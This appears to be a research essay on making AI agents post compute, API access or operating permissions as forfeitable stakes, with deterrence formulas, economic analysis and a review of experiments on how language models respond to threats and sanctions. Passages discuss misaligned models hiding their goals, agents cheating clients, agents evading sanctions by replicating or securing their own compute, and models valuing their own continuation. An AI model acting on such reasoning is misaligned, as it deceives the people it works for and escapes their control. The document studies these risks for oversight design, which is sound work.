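# Compute, access and permissions as collateral for AI agents

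## How stakes work, and why money may be the wrong stake for an AI agent

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions towards a goal with little human supervision. It may move funds, write and run code, or hire other agents. When someone delegates work, the party doing it may gain more by cheating than by keeping the agreement. One old remedy is a stake, also called collateral, which that party agrees to forfeit if it cheats. Most published schemes for AI agents use money as the stake. An in-kind stake would be something the agent uses to act, such as computing time, access to a model, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or permission to operate.

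*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a report for Fortune, opens with a user who hires an agent to turn $10,000 into Canadian dollars by the end of the day. The agent misreads its parameters, places an unauthorised leveraged bet and loses the capital. Suppose instead that the agent can cheat by slightly misreporting the exchange rate and keeping the $300 difference. Before the user releases the money, the agent posts a stake, which it loses if an evaluator later finds that it broke the agreement.

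### The deterrence condition

Misconduct does not pay when

p × L ≥ G

where p is the chance that a cheating agent forfeits its stake, L is the loss that forfeiture causes the agent, and G is the gain from cheating. With G at $300 and p at one in four, L has to be at least $1,200. A stake of $1,000 falls short, because the expected loss is $250 and cheating still nets $50. If the chance of forfeiture drops to one in eight, the required loss doubles to $2,400.

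Those figures assume that the agent keeps the $300 even when the evaluator catches it. If the user gets the $300 back in that case, the agent's expected gain is only $225, and a loss of $900 is enough. If the evaluator also mistakenly penalizes honest agents with probability f, an honest agent loses f × L on average, and the condition becomes (p − f) × L ≥ G. An error rate of 5% raises the required loss from $1,200 to $1,500, and an honest agent then loses an average of $75 per job, which it will presumably add to its fee.

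Since p and L multiply, a system can make up for low collateral by checking more. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes a network that does this, in which people with spare chips run AI models for strangers. The network holds back each worker's pay for a set number of days as collateral. A worker who earns one cent a job, does 1,000 jobs a day and waits seven days for payment has $70 at stake after the first seven days. The network audits workers at a rate inversely proportional to their current stake, so it audits newcomers heavily and established workers little. A quarantined worker can rejoin under a new name for free, but its collateral starts again from zero. This network uses money to secure the supply of compute, whereas a compute stake would make compute the collateral.

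### Holding the stake and taking it

Escrow means a third party or a program holds the stake until the agreement ends. Forfeiture, which blockchain developers call slashing, means taking away all or part of the stake after a finding of misconduct. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a procedure in which the agent puts a financial stake into escrow before it starts work. The work counts as successful unless the client challenges it within a dispute period and posts a matching bond. If automatic resolution fails, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that moves funds when its conditions are met) releases or slashes the stake.

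Under such a procedure, p is the product of several chances, so it can be small even when each chance is better than even. If a client notices six cheats in ten, challenges seven in ten of those and wins six in ten of the challenges, p is about one in four.

A stake can be deposited or pledged in use. The agent can't use a deposited stake while the pledge lasts, just as the owner of a pawned watch can't wear it. The agent keeps the use of a stake pledged in use unless it defaults, as with a mortgaged house. For cash the difference is modest, since a deposit costs the agent roughly what it could have earned on the money. For working assets it can matter a great deal. An agent that deposits its computing time has less of it for the job the stake secures, whereas an agent that pledges its access to a service can keep calling the service until it is found to have defaulted. The weakness of pledging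 in use is that use consumes some assets. A lender can still seize a house after someone has lived in it for ten years, but nobody can seize a chip-hour that has been spent.

Reputation is a familiar stake that an agent can keep using while it is pledged. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an agent that builds a good reputation, earns from the demand it brings, and can at any time exploit it in one opportunistic act. Reputation restrains the agent less when the agent can easily open a new identity and quickly rebuild a credible record. Similarly, for any stake, L cannot be much larger than the replacement cost, which is the money and time the agent needs to regain an equivalent of what it lost.

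### The money-based baseline

The Agentic Risk Standard, published in *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026), is a detailed example of a scheme built on money. It sorts jobs by what the user can lose before anyone can check the result. If the agent is making slides or writing a report, the user can lose only the fee, so the fee is held in escrow until an evaluator has passed the work. If the agent handles the user's own funds, holding the fee in escrow does not cover what the user could lose. For these jobs, the standard adds an optional underwriter, a party that takes on risk in return for a premium. The underwriter prices the job, may demand collateral from the agent, and reimburses the user if a covered failure occurs.

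Their running example is an exchange of $10 into Canadian dollars:

- The user offers a fee of $0.50, the agent asks for $2.00, and both sign the agreement at $2.00. The user's side locks the fee in escrow.
- The underwriter quotes a premium of $0.20, which the user pays, and requires $1 of collateral, which the agent locks in a vault. If the agent refuses, the job can go ahead only if the human user explicitly accepts the full risk.
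- The system releases the $10. The agent makes the exchange through a bank and submits the receipt, and an evaluator checks it against the agreement.
- On success the agent gets its fee and its dollar back. On a covered failure such as an unauthorised transfer, the fee returns to the user, the agent can lose the collateral, and the underwriter pays the user's claim up to the agreed limit.

The stake in this example is far too small to meet the deterrence condition. An agent that took the $10 would lose a $1 deposit and a $2 fee, so theft would pay even if detection were certain. But the standard exists mainly to compensate users. In the accompanying simulation, the underwriter sets collateral as D = σ(q) × M, where M is the sum entrusted to the agent, q is the estimated chance of failure, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The premium is the expected loss on the uncovered part,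 q × (1 − σ(q)) × M, plus a loading for costs and profit. If the $10 example followed the same rule, a $1 deposit and a $0.20 premium would imply a failure chance of about 2.2% before any loading. Neither formula includes the gain from cheating, and the simulation treats the chance of failure as a fixed trait of the agent that more collateral does not lower.

Money is the obvious stake for compensating users, because forfeited funds can go directly to a user who has lost money. Hua and colleagues consider only monetary assets, to keep their model of losses clear. They say extending it to other assets is straightforward but depends heavily on context.

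### What a dollar is worth to an agent

In the exchange example, a $1,200 stake counted as a $1,200 loss, which is close enough for a human trader. But L measures how much worse the agent does by its own goals, and it is far from clear that losing money matters to an AI agent's goals at all. The cash in the vault will often belong to the company that runs the agent. The company has good reason to care about losing it, and may supervise or retrain its system as a result, but in that case the stake deters the company rather than the agent.

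*Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law article, argues that AI agents do not by default explicitly value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. Building in such values could backfire. An agent that valued its own funds would have a conflict of interest with the person it works for, and one that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about what happens to them. Often, nothing carries over from one language model call to the next unless developers build in continuity. If that is right, it also counts against in-kind stakes, because an agent that cares only about its current task loses nothing if a provider later cancels its account.

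The best reply comes from *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI agents act through registered companies whose property the law can confiscate. The paper defines an agent as something whose behaviour promotes particular goals. Its "resource constraint thesis" is that pursuing any goal takes resources, so whoever controls an agent's resources has leverage over its choices. This holds even if the agent does not fear sanctions or care about its own existence, as long as it recognises that it will fail without resources. Compute is the most basic resource, because an agent cannot run without it, and more of it allows more reasoning steps and more copies working in parallel.

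This argument also supports using money as a stake, at least in part. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) points out that money makes nearly all final goals easier to reach, so an AI system may seek it as a means to something else. Denton writes in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, that an agent could, for example, use funds to hire people for tasks it cannot complete, buy computing resources to replicate itself, or advertise on social media.

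So the defensible worry is that an agent may want money only for what it buys, not that agents do not care about money at all. Forfeiting $1,200 would then set the agent back only as much as the money would have helped it reach its goal, which could be a great deal or nothing. If the exchange agent's operator has already paid for all the computing and data the agent will need, taking the money in the cash vault does not affect the agent's work, but losing access to the trading platform ends it.

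Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models an AI system that wants only paperclips and needs zinc that humans own. It can trade for the zinc or steal it. The system does best if it steals without being punished and worst if it is punished, so a credible sanction makes trade the better choice. Thompson lists possible sanctions, including fines, caps on electricity and compute, loss of internet access and forfeiture of posted bonds, but the model combines them into one number, the payoff from being punished. This is harmless for Thompson's purpose, but it obscures the difference between losing money and losing compute. A fine and a compute cap of the same price do the same damage only if the system can readily turn money into compute.

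### Four assets an agent could pledge

Compute is processing time on AI chips. Providers measure it in chip-hours or in model tokens, the fragments of text a language model reads and writes. A compute credit is a prepaid claim on future compute from a particular provider. *ClawCoin* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents cannot pass usage quotas to one another or spend one vendor's prepaid balance with another vendor. An outside escrow agent would therefore struggle to hold such credits, so the provider that issued them is the natural party to freeze them.

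API access is an account's right to call a model or service over the internet. An agent can keep using this access while it is pledged as collateral, because the provider can cut it off later. Denton argues that withdrawing access to payment systems could in effect work as a kill switch, because an AI system without that access cannot act at a meaningful scale in today's economy.

The value of model weights as a stake depends on who controls the compute needed to run them. Weights seem a less promising stake because anyone who holds the file can copy it, and losing one copy matters little if another survives. But *How to Count AIs* stresses that weights can do nothing without resources to run on.

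An operating permission is an authorisation from an owner, platform or regulator to take a certain kind of action, such as trading on a client's behalf. *How to Count AIs* includes such rights among an agent's resources, along with licences to operate machinery and access to investments reserved for accredited investors.

All of these stakes work only if the agent cannot get a substitute from a source beyond its counterparties' reach. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that economic sanctions and legal liability may lose their effect on an uncontrolled AI system once it can replicate and secure its own compute or energy. In-kind stakes would probably stop working at the same point.

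### Where the idea has appeared

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) contains the one direct proposal for a stake made of compute. The paper designs a market in which an agent's score on robustness tests caps the economic actions open to it. Near the end, while discussing enforcement, Baxi suggests "compute bonds", in which agents deposit GPU-hours (time on the graphics processors that run AI models) or inference credits, and forfeit them if they violate a contract or drop to a lower permission tier. The proposal takes up two sentences, is listed beside reputation and escrowed payment, and leaves the detailed design to future work.

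The rest of the architecture supplies some of what a compute bond would need. The chance of a spot audit rises with the time since the last one, which helps in estimating p. Each contract also carries a penalty for violations, and the agent's tier limits the total penalties it can have outstanding. But Baxi never converts a penalty into GPU-hours, says who would hold them, or asks how losing them would affect the agent. The formal results do not depend on these details, since they hold for any enforcement mechanism that keeps agents within their limits. The proposal to forfeit the bond on every demotion looks like a mistake. An agent can lose its tier by failing an audit or by letting its certification go stale, so the rule would punish lapsed certificates as well as broken promises.

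Searches of research preprints and the wider web found no second proposal for using compute as a stake, though they did not cover forums or news. Two related ideas did appear. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests "capability sanctions" for agents that collude, such as closing their communication channels, removing shared memory and revoking the right to call certain tools or APIs. The agent loses the same kind of thing as it would under an in-kind stake, but it has pledged nothing beforehand, and the sanction works only if somebody already controls the agent's tools. Li and colleagues describe a payment token that follows an index of what AI models cost to run, so that agents can quote prices and hold funds in escrow in a unit that keeps pace with their main expense. The token is a financial claim and gives no direct right to computing time,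 so an agent that forfeited it would still be losing money.

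## When the unit of a stake changes what the agent loses

The main case for in-kind stakes is that agents need resources whatever their goals, as *How to Count AIs* points out. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot doesn't value computers in themselves, but it needs computing power to choose its moves, and it can't win any more games if someone unplugs it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that some intermediate aims raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Computing power is one of his examples.

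If this is right, a client can find something an agent would do worse without, even if the client doesn't know what the agent ultimately wants. Taking the chess robot's processors damages its chess directly, whereas emptying its bank account does so only by depriving it of whatever the money would have bought. Compute and the freedom to act therefore seem to make better stakes than cash, because the agent can use them directly to pursue its goal.

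Omohundro's robot wants money too, to buy chess books and hire tutors. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) also lists money alongside energy and compute. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that it can bring about. An all-purpose resource enlarges this set in every direction, and Tarsney proves that an agent which prefers some outcomes to others will then almost surely do strictly better, whatever its preferences are. Tarsney grants that treating any real resource as useful for every end takes quite a bit of idealisation. Even if a resource were useful for every end, the theorem would show only that losing it makes the agent worse off, while the deterrence condition depends on how much worse off. For example, the theorem is consistent with an agent that would be very slightly worse off without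 1,000 GPU-hours and will still risk them by cheating for $300.

Critics of instrumental convergence mostly dispute the inference that an agent will pursue something because it is useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that money serves many of a person's goals, but few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would help most people achieve their ends, yet most sensibly don't try to become billionaires, because trying takes time and will probably fail. Much of this criticism doesn't apply to stakes, since the agent already holds what it pledges. For the stake to deter cheating, the agent only has to prefer keeping the asset to whatever it would gain by cheating.

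Another of Gallow's findings is harder to answer. If an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, though there is a bias towards choices that leave the agent more choices later. So we can't safely assume that a given agent cares much about a given asset.

### When the unit makes no difference

Suppose an agent holds m dollars and h GPU-hours, and can buy or sell GPU-hours immediately, in any quantity, at c dollars each. Any plan it might adopt uses some number of hours, x, and some amount of money, y, for everything else. The agent can afford the plan exactly when

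y + c × x ≤ m + c × h

The right-hand side is the agent's total wealth. Forfeiting either k hours or c × k dollars lowers it by c × k. Both forfeitures therefore leave the agent with the same possible plans, so its best remaining plan and its loss are the same in both cases, whatever its goal.

For this derivation, the agent only has to care about what it can do with its holdings, as opposed to the holdings themselves. Its goal need not be monetary, and its attitude to risk doesn't matter. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems so that each extra unit of resources matters less to them, and it treats money and compute alike as resources. That simplification is reasonable with free trade, because diminishing returns change both losses equally.

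*The Form of Transfers* (2024), a handbook chapter on cash and in-kind aid, describes a version of this result for welfare payments. Recipients are indifferent between in-kind aid and its value in cash as long as the aid provides no more of a good than they would have consumed if given the cash. A family that spends $400 a month on food is as well off with $200 of groceries as with $200 in cash, because the groceries free up $200 of its own money. If the groceries exceed what the family would have bought, it weakly prefers the cash. The same reasoning applies in reverse to forfeiture, so an agent that can replace the hours it loses, and would choose to, loses only their price.

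Omohundro describes a "resource balance principle", under which a rational system shifts resources among its parts until an extra unit contributes equally everywhere. A chess robot that could trade would apply the same principle to its budget, moving money between processors and tutors until the last $2.50 spent on either won it the same number of games. At that point, losing one GPU-hour would reduce its wins by as much as losing $2.50. This holds even though processors may well help the robot directly and money only indirectly, because the robot already allowed for that when deciding how much of each to hold.

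The two losses can also be equal because both are zero. If an agent cares only about one project and has more money than the project requires, it can replace forfeited hours with the surplus, so neither stake gives it a reason to behave.

### When the agent can't trade freely

The equivalence requires a single price for buying and selling, immediate delivery, and an account that allows the agent to trade. Prepaid credits with one provider don't meet these conditions, because agents generally can't transfer such credits to one another.

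If the agent can sell hours but can't buy them, losing 1,000 hours is at least as bad as losing $2,500 in cash, whatever the agent's goal. After forfeiting the cash, it can sell 1,000 hours at $2.50 each and end up where forfeiting the hours would have left it. If it can buy hours but can't sell them, losing the hours is at most as bad as losing the cash, because it can buy the hours back and end up where forfeiting the cash would have left it.

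If the agent can neither buy nor sell, there is no general answer to whether losing cash or losing hours would hurt it more. Losing cash would rule out some plans that losing hours would not, and vice versa. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that predicts the choices of agents with unknown goals can rank every pair of options, so choosing a different definition of power wouldn't remove this kind of difficulty. To compare the two stakes, a client has to find out what the agent is trying to do.

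Virtual prices, a concept from the economics of rationing, can express the size of the difference. Neary and Roberts, in *The Theory of Household Behaviour under Rationing*, use them to analyse households that can't buy as much as they would like. *Rationnement dans les systèmes de demande* (Barten and Bettendorf, 1995) defines a good's virtual price as the price at which a buyer free of rationing would choose the rationed amount. If a GPU-hour has a virtual price of v and a market price of c, forfeiting a small number of hours, k, costs the agent about v × k in money terms, while forfeiting a cash stake with the same market value costs it c × k. The in-kind stake therefore deters v/c times as much.

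When an agent is short of compute, the compute it stakes is worth more to it (v) than the market price (c), perhaps far more. When it has a surplus it can't sell, v is below c and may be zero. If it can trade compute freely, v equals c, and it loses the same amount whether the stake is in compute or money.

How far v rises in a shortage depends on what else the agent could use. *Rationing, Quantity Constraints, and Consumption Theory* (Howard, 1977) shows that a consumer's response to a change in a quantity limit depends on how well the goods substitute for one another. For an AI agent, the substitutes might be older chips, a smaller model or a human contractor. If any of these works nearly as well, v will stay close to c.

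An agent that forfeits all of its compute, including the compute it runs on, can't order more, even if the market is well supplied and the agent has money. An operator, another copy of the agent or a standing instruction has to make the purchase. This is probably the most literal difference between compute and cash, but it applies only to the last few hours of compute an agent holds, and a client that wants the current job finished will hesitate to take those.

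### A bond of 1,000 GPU-hours

An agent holds $10,000 and 2,000 GPU-hours, which trade at $2.50 each. It signs an agreement that runs until Wednesday evening and deposits a bond of either 1,000 GPU-hours or $2,500. Its own project needs 2,000 GPU-hours by Friday evening. If it keeps the agreement, it gets any pledged hours back on Wednesday and can use them all before the deadline by running about 21 chips in parallel.

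Suppose the agent would pay up to $20,000 to finish the project on time, and has a use for any dollars left over. Suppose too that any hours left after a missed deadline are still worth $2.50 each the following week.

| Situation | If the agent forfeits 1,000 hours | If the agent forfeits $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Open market | It buys 1,000 hours for $2,500 and finishes. Loss: $2,500 | It finishes with $7,500 left. Loss: $2,500 |
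| Capacity sold out until next week | It misses the deadline, with $10,000 and 1,000 hours left. Loss: $17,500 | It finishes with $7,500 left. Loss: $2,500 |
| Project needs only 1,000 hours, and spare hours are worthless | It finishes with $10,000 left. Loss: nothing | It finishes with $7,500 left. Loss: $2,500 |

With a one-in-four chance of forfeiture, the cash bond deters cheating for gains of up to $625 in all three situations. The compute bond has the same market price throughout, but it deters cheating for gains of up to $625 in the open market, up to $4,375 when capacity is sold out, and not at all when the hours are surplus.

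The contrast is sharper for an agent that cares only about the project and has no use for leftover money. In the open market, neither bond deters it, because it finishes on time even if it loses the bond. When capacity is sold out, the compute bond puts the whole project at risk, but a cash bond would not deter the agent even if it took all $10,000. This is the best case for in-kind stakes that the example can produce, and it depends on the shortage, since the agent needs just as much compute in the open market.

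When compute is "sold out", an agent can usually still buy it at some price. If another customer will resell 1,000 hours at $6 each, the agent pays $6,000 to finish a $20,000 project, and its loss falls from $17,500 to $6,000. A client who had foreseen that price could have got the same deterrence by asking for $6,000 in cash. Part of a compute bond's advantage is therefore that its value adjusts with the price of compute. A money stake could do some of this if it followed an index of compute prices, as the payment token described by Li and colleagues does.

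When the deposit is returned matters as much as its price. If the agreement ran until the following Monday instead of Wednesday, with capacity sold out, an agent that had deposited 1,000 hours would miss its Friday deadline even if it behaved perfectly. Cheating would then risk only the later value of the hours, $2,500 on these assumptions, because the project would be lost either way. An honest agent would end up $15,000 worse off for having posted the bond, with 2,000 hours worth $5,000 instead of a finished project worth $20,000, so it would presumably refuse the job. A deposit of compute puts more at stake than its price in money only if the agent would get it back in time to use it but couldn't get a replacement in time. In the example, the shortage would have to last through most of the two days between the end of the bond and the deadline.

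### Copies, finished goals and other needs

Even when an asset is scarce, threatening to take it away doesn't help if the agent can achieve its goal without it. Another copy of the agent might do the work, for example. Bostrom notes that software agents can make exact duplicates of themselves, so preserving one implementation need not matter much to them. Omohundro agrees that losing one copy of many is less of a catastrophe, but expects each copy to keep protecting itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

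Copying an agent weakens some in-kind stakes much more than others. If a platform bans one account, a copy with a different account can carry on. But copying an agent doesn't create more chip-hours, so if all the copies draw on the same pool of compute, forfeiting 1,000 hours takes those hours away from every copy. In this respect, compute looks like a stronger stake than access.

It also matters whose losses a copy cares about. Forethought describes two extremes in its discussion of paying AI systems to cooperate. Under "equal caring", an instance (one running copy of a model) values other instances' resources as much as its own, so a payment to one motivates them all. Under "zero caring", each instance needs its own payment. If the stake is a bond of compute hours, a zero-caring instance whose run ends on Wednesday night loses nothing when the client seizes the bond on Thursday, even if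 other instances badly needed the hours. Equal caring lets one pooled stake restrain every instance, but instances with plenty of compute can then make up the loss for the one that forfeits.

A later model might also take over the goal. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers a misaligned model that hides its real aims and expects a more capable model to replace it. The successor might happen to share its goals, but Redwood Research basically rules this out if the goals concern the model itself, and thinks it unlikely if they are one draw from the many sets of goals that training could produce. Developers could make it even less likely by changing the training data between models. The earlier model could instead hope that a successor rewards it for past help, or try to influence the successor's training, but Redwood Research finds neither very promising. On this view,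 a misaligned model can't count on anyone to keep pursuing its goals, so taking away its means of acting would be a real loss to it.

By contrast, an agent that cares only about its assigned task seems to lose little when it forfeits an in-kind stake. If the task is to write a client's report, another model can write it, and the client has good reason to arrange that. A deadline may still make the stake matter, since handing over the work takes time. Otherwise, in-kind stakes seem to be least effective on agents whose only goals are the jobs their users give them, even though the stakes are meant for hired agents. Such an agent may also have little reason to cheat for its own benefit, but it could still cheat one party to complete a task for another.

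Compute is also a weak stake for an agent whose goal is nearly finished. Bostrom discusses an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still use resources to check and recheck the count, so extra resources never become completely worthless to it. But the benefit of each new check falls steeply. Losing staked compute would still matter to this agent, but far too little to outweigh any sizeable gain.

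Cheating can reduce the compute an agent needs to reach its goal, so that it loses less by forfeiting a compute bond. Suppose the agreement in the GPU example forbids the agent to use the client's private data, and that using the data would cut the agent's own project from 2,000 hours to 1,000. If the agent uses the data, it no longer needs the hours it pledged, so it can forfeit them and still finish on Friday, even with capacity sold out. Anyone who sizes a compute bond by how much compute an honest agent needs will miss this. A cash bond is less prone to this problem, provided the agent has some further use for money.

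Finally, the agent's goal may depend on something other than compute. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model an agent whose available actions depend on its resources. A resource has positive value in their model as long as the agent's best strategy includes an action it could take only with that resource. Their definition of a resource includes technologies and seems to cover permissions too. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. This agent has no direct use for GPU-hours beyond the few it needs to place and track an order, and collecting more would delay the milk. Losing access to its store account would hurt it far more than losing spare GPU-hours.

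The scarce resource may also be money. Suppose an agent has plenty of compute credits that it can't sell, and has to pay a $2,000 filing fee by Friday out of its last $2,500 in cash. If it forfeited the cash, it couldn't pay the fee and its plan would fail, while forfeiting $2,500 worth of credits would make no difference.

### What an AI system might want

Most of these examples assume a goal that someone else could observe. Nobody knows a misaligned model's goal, so proposals to bargain with such models are vague about what to offer. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the offer as "money, maybe, or compute". It helps to separate wants the model could satisfy soon, wants for long-run resources, and concerns about how people should treat it or how it should behave.

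In the short run, a model might want a high reward for its current task, compute to use as it likes, or a promise that nobody will run its copies on certain inputs. In-kind stakes suit these wants best. A model with an account it can spend from can buy compute, but it can't buy control over its own copies. Only the company that holds the weights can grant that control, and if the company takes it back, the model can't get it elsewhere. The drawback of in-kind stakes is that if a model starts with nothing, the company must first give it something to pledge.

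A model might instead want resources or influence far into the future. Redwood Research suggests paying such a model by donating to a foundation, which could spend the money on computing power for the model to reflect on its values, on a cause the model favours, or on running copies of it. Money can serve all of these purposes because there is time to convert it. Most shortages of compute end within years, and v moves back towards c. For a model with long-run aims, a stake of compute should therefore do about as well as a fund of equal value, or worse if the claim expires. The exceptions are again things that only one party can supply, such as keeping the model's weights safe or giving it a say over its future copies.

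The third group consists of non-consequentialist concerns, which are about principles rather than results. A model might have absorbed from human writing the idea that it is wrong to deceive someone who genuinely offers to cooperate, and it would then keep the agreement without a stake. It might equally have absorbed the idea that someone treated as property is allowed to deceive their owner. A stake of cash or compute would not directly change that belief, and threatening to take away the model's means of acting could conceivably strengthen it. Such a model might still care somewhat about results, in which case a large enough stake could outweigh the principle, but compute has no obvious advantage over money here.

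A stake gives little control over an agent that can easily replace it, even if the stake is close to what the agent wants. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* uses the example of a hungry dog. A trainer can steer the dog with food as long as obedience is its best way of getting fed, but the dog has much less reason to obey if there is a spilled stash nearby. Likewise, nothing is closer to the chess robot's goal than its chess program, but confiscating one copy delays the robot by only a few seconds if it can download another. A compute stake has an advantage over a stake of the same value in money when compute is scarce and has no adequate substitute during the period when the agent needs it.

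## How AI models respond to threatened losses

An agent that needs compute has a reason to protect compute it has staked, but a language model may not act on that reason. Existing experiments test this only indirectly. In most, researchers threaten the model in words or deduct points in a game, so the model never risks an asset it was using for its own project.

### Threats and tips in prompts

Some users believe that AI models work better when offered a tip or threatened. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested this on five models from OpenAI and Google in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* (2025). They compared a plain prompt with eight variations. Two offered tips, one of a thousand dollars and the other of a trillion. Others threatened to punch the model, or to shut it down and replace it unless it got the right answer in 100 out of 100 trials. Each model answered 198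 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, 25 times each under every prompt.

Testing eight prompt variations on five models gave 40 comparisons with the plain prompt for each set of questions. Five of the science comparisons and ten of the engineering comparisons were statistically significant, but they followed no useful pattern. The shutdown threat, written as a forwarded email, sharply lowered both Gemini models' engineering scores because they responded to the email instead of answering the question. The one notable gain came from a story about a mother's cancer treatment and a billion-dollar reward, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by close to 10 percentage points. Accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 points or fell by as much as 35, though with 25 attempts per question some of that may be noise.

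These results are good evidence that threatening a chatbot is not a good way to get better exam answers, but weak evidence about the effect of stakes. Exam accuracy depends mostly on a model's abilities, while a stake is meant to influence its choices. The models also had nothing to lose, because no threat was real and each question was a separate conversation.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. When the prompt threatened a loss of money, the model's rating of its own motivation before the task rose from 81 to 89 and its answers grew about 4% longer. Its performance score did not improve (5.06, against 5.11 without the threat). A threat of punishment raised the rating to 86 and lowered performance slightly, to 4.99.

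### Do stated preferences work as incentives?

To choose a stake, a client might offer a model pairs of outcomes and see which it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) did this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. Each outcome was either a policy or a number of lives saved, among people of a given nationality or religion or among animals of a given species. They fitted a ranking to some of each model's choices, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of the rest, so by this measure the models' preferences were very consistent.

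Zhou and Ackerman then used the same outcomes as prizes. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of three language models compared the entries without seeing the prizes. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is no better than chance.

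The models could have done better work. When the prompt stressed that the competition was important and that the model had to perform well, entries won 76.8% of comparisons. The prize also affected their work, since entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no sponsor.

All of these prizes were benefits to others, so a model might still respond differently to losing its own compute halfway through a project. But the results are a reason not to size a bond by asking a model how it ranks dollars, GPU-hours and continued access, because a model could give consistent answers and then behave as if they didn't matter.

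Answers about money also change with the wording and the setting. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, asked seven recent models to make 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. From the answers they estimated each model's discount rate, k, which in the standard formula gives the present value V of an amount A due in D days:

V = A / (1 + k × D)

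The models initially gave patient answers, with median values of k between 0.0003 and 0.006. Telling a model that it was under pressure raised k 2.8-fold on average in a fresh conversation. The same sentence raised k 12.6-fold when the model had already answered the questions once. Ozer and Nti conclude that models treat a repeated question as a request to answer differently.

Discounting matters for stakes because an agent usually gains from cheating immediately and forfeits its stake later. In the earlier example, a $1,200 stake was just enough to deter an agent from taking $300 when the chance of forfeiture was one in four. If forfeiture comes 30 days later, an agent with a k of 0.006 treats it as a loss of about $1,017. If k is 12.6 times higher, that falls to about $367. The questionnaire used hypothetical dollars, so these figures are not a basis for setting bonds, but they show how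 much a single sentence can change a model's apparent concern for later losses.

### Games with sanctions

In a public goods game, each player decides how many tokens to pay into a shared pot, which grows and is then split equally. Each player does best by keeping its own tokens, even though the group does best if everyone pays in. Experimenters often let players pay to punish one another, which makes the game a rough model of deterrence.

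In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds, giving each copy 20 tokens per round. At the start of each round, every copy chose between two groups. Members of one group could spend a token to take three tokens from another member or to give another member one token. Members of the other group could not punish or reward each other.

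Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and chose the group with sanctions more than 99% of the time. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed 5.4 tokens and chose that group only 28% of the time. Every model rewarded others more often than it punished them, whereas people in the original experiment punished more often.

The sanctions did not necessarily cause Llama's high contributions, because the agents chose their own groups, and a model that cooperates anyway may be happy to join a group that can punish free-riders. Llama also punished very rarely, but this is hard to interpret because a threat that works doesn't need to be carried out. The behaviour of o1-mini suggests that the agents that most need deterring may avoid voluntary bonds.

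In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a four-player, ten-round game with and without punishment to isolate its effect. The players were copies of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models, in six sizes. Punishment lowered final-round contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens out of 20. In the human experiments Teo used for comparison, punishment raised contributions by about 12 tokens.

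The punishments could have been large enough to work, since four punishment points would have cancelled the 12 tokens a player gained by withholding all 20. But at three of the six sizes, the agents clearly directed more punishment at players who had contributed more. In the deterrence condition with mistaken penalties, (p − f) × L ≥ G, this makes f larger than p, so heavier punishment gives an agent even less reason to contribute. These runs therefore provide little evidence about how a model responds to a well-aimed sanction.

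The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, mostly punished low contributors, yet its final contributions still fell slightly, from 8.0 to 7.5 tokens. This is the study's most direct evidence against deterrence, but it comes from one model, and the software treated any punishment it couldn't read as zero, which probably weakened the sanctions.

Teo also renamed the punishment without changing its effect. The 14-billion-parameter model contributed 5.9 tokens in the final round when the prompt called the sanctions "points" and 10.7 when it called them "punishment". At three of the four model sizes that Teo tested this way, changing the label made more difference than adding the sanctions had.

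Newer models also differ in how they behave after accepting a penalty. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The researchers told two copies of a model how the previous round had ended. Each copy could then apologise and offer to take over some of the other's penalty. When one copy had defected, both copies of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated after an apology with such an offer, while those of Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3 did not.

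These results suggest that willingness to post a stake would be a more reliable sign of good faith to a client with some models than with others. They don't show that paying compensation causes cooperation, because the models chose when to offer it. The payments also changed only the penalties the models saw before their next move, so they cost nothing in later rounds.

### A financial agent that might lose its job

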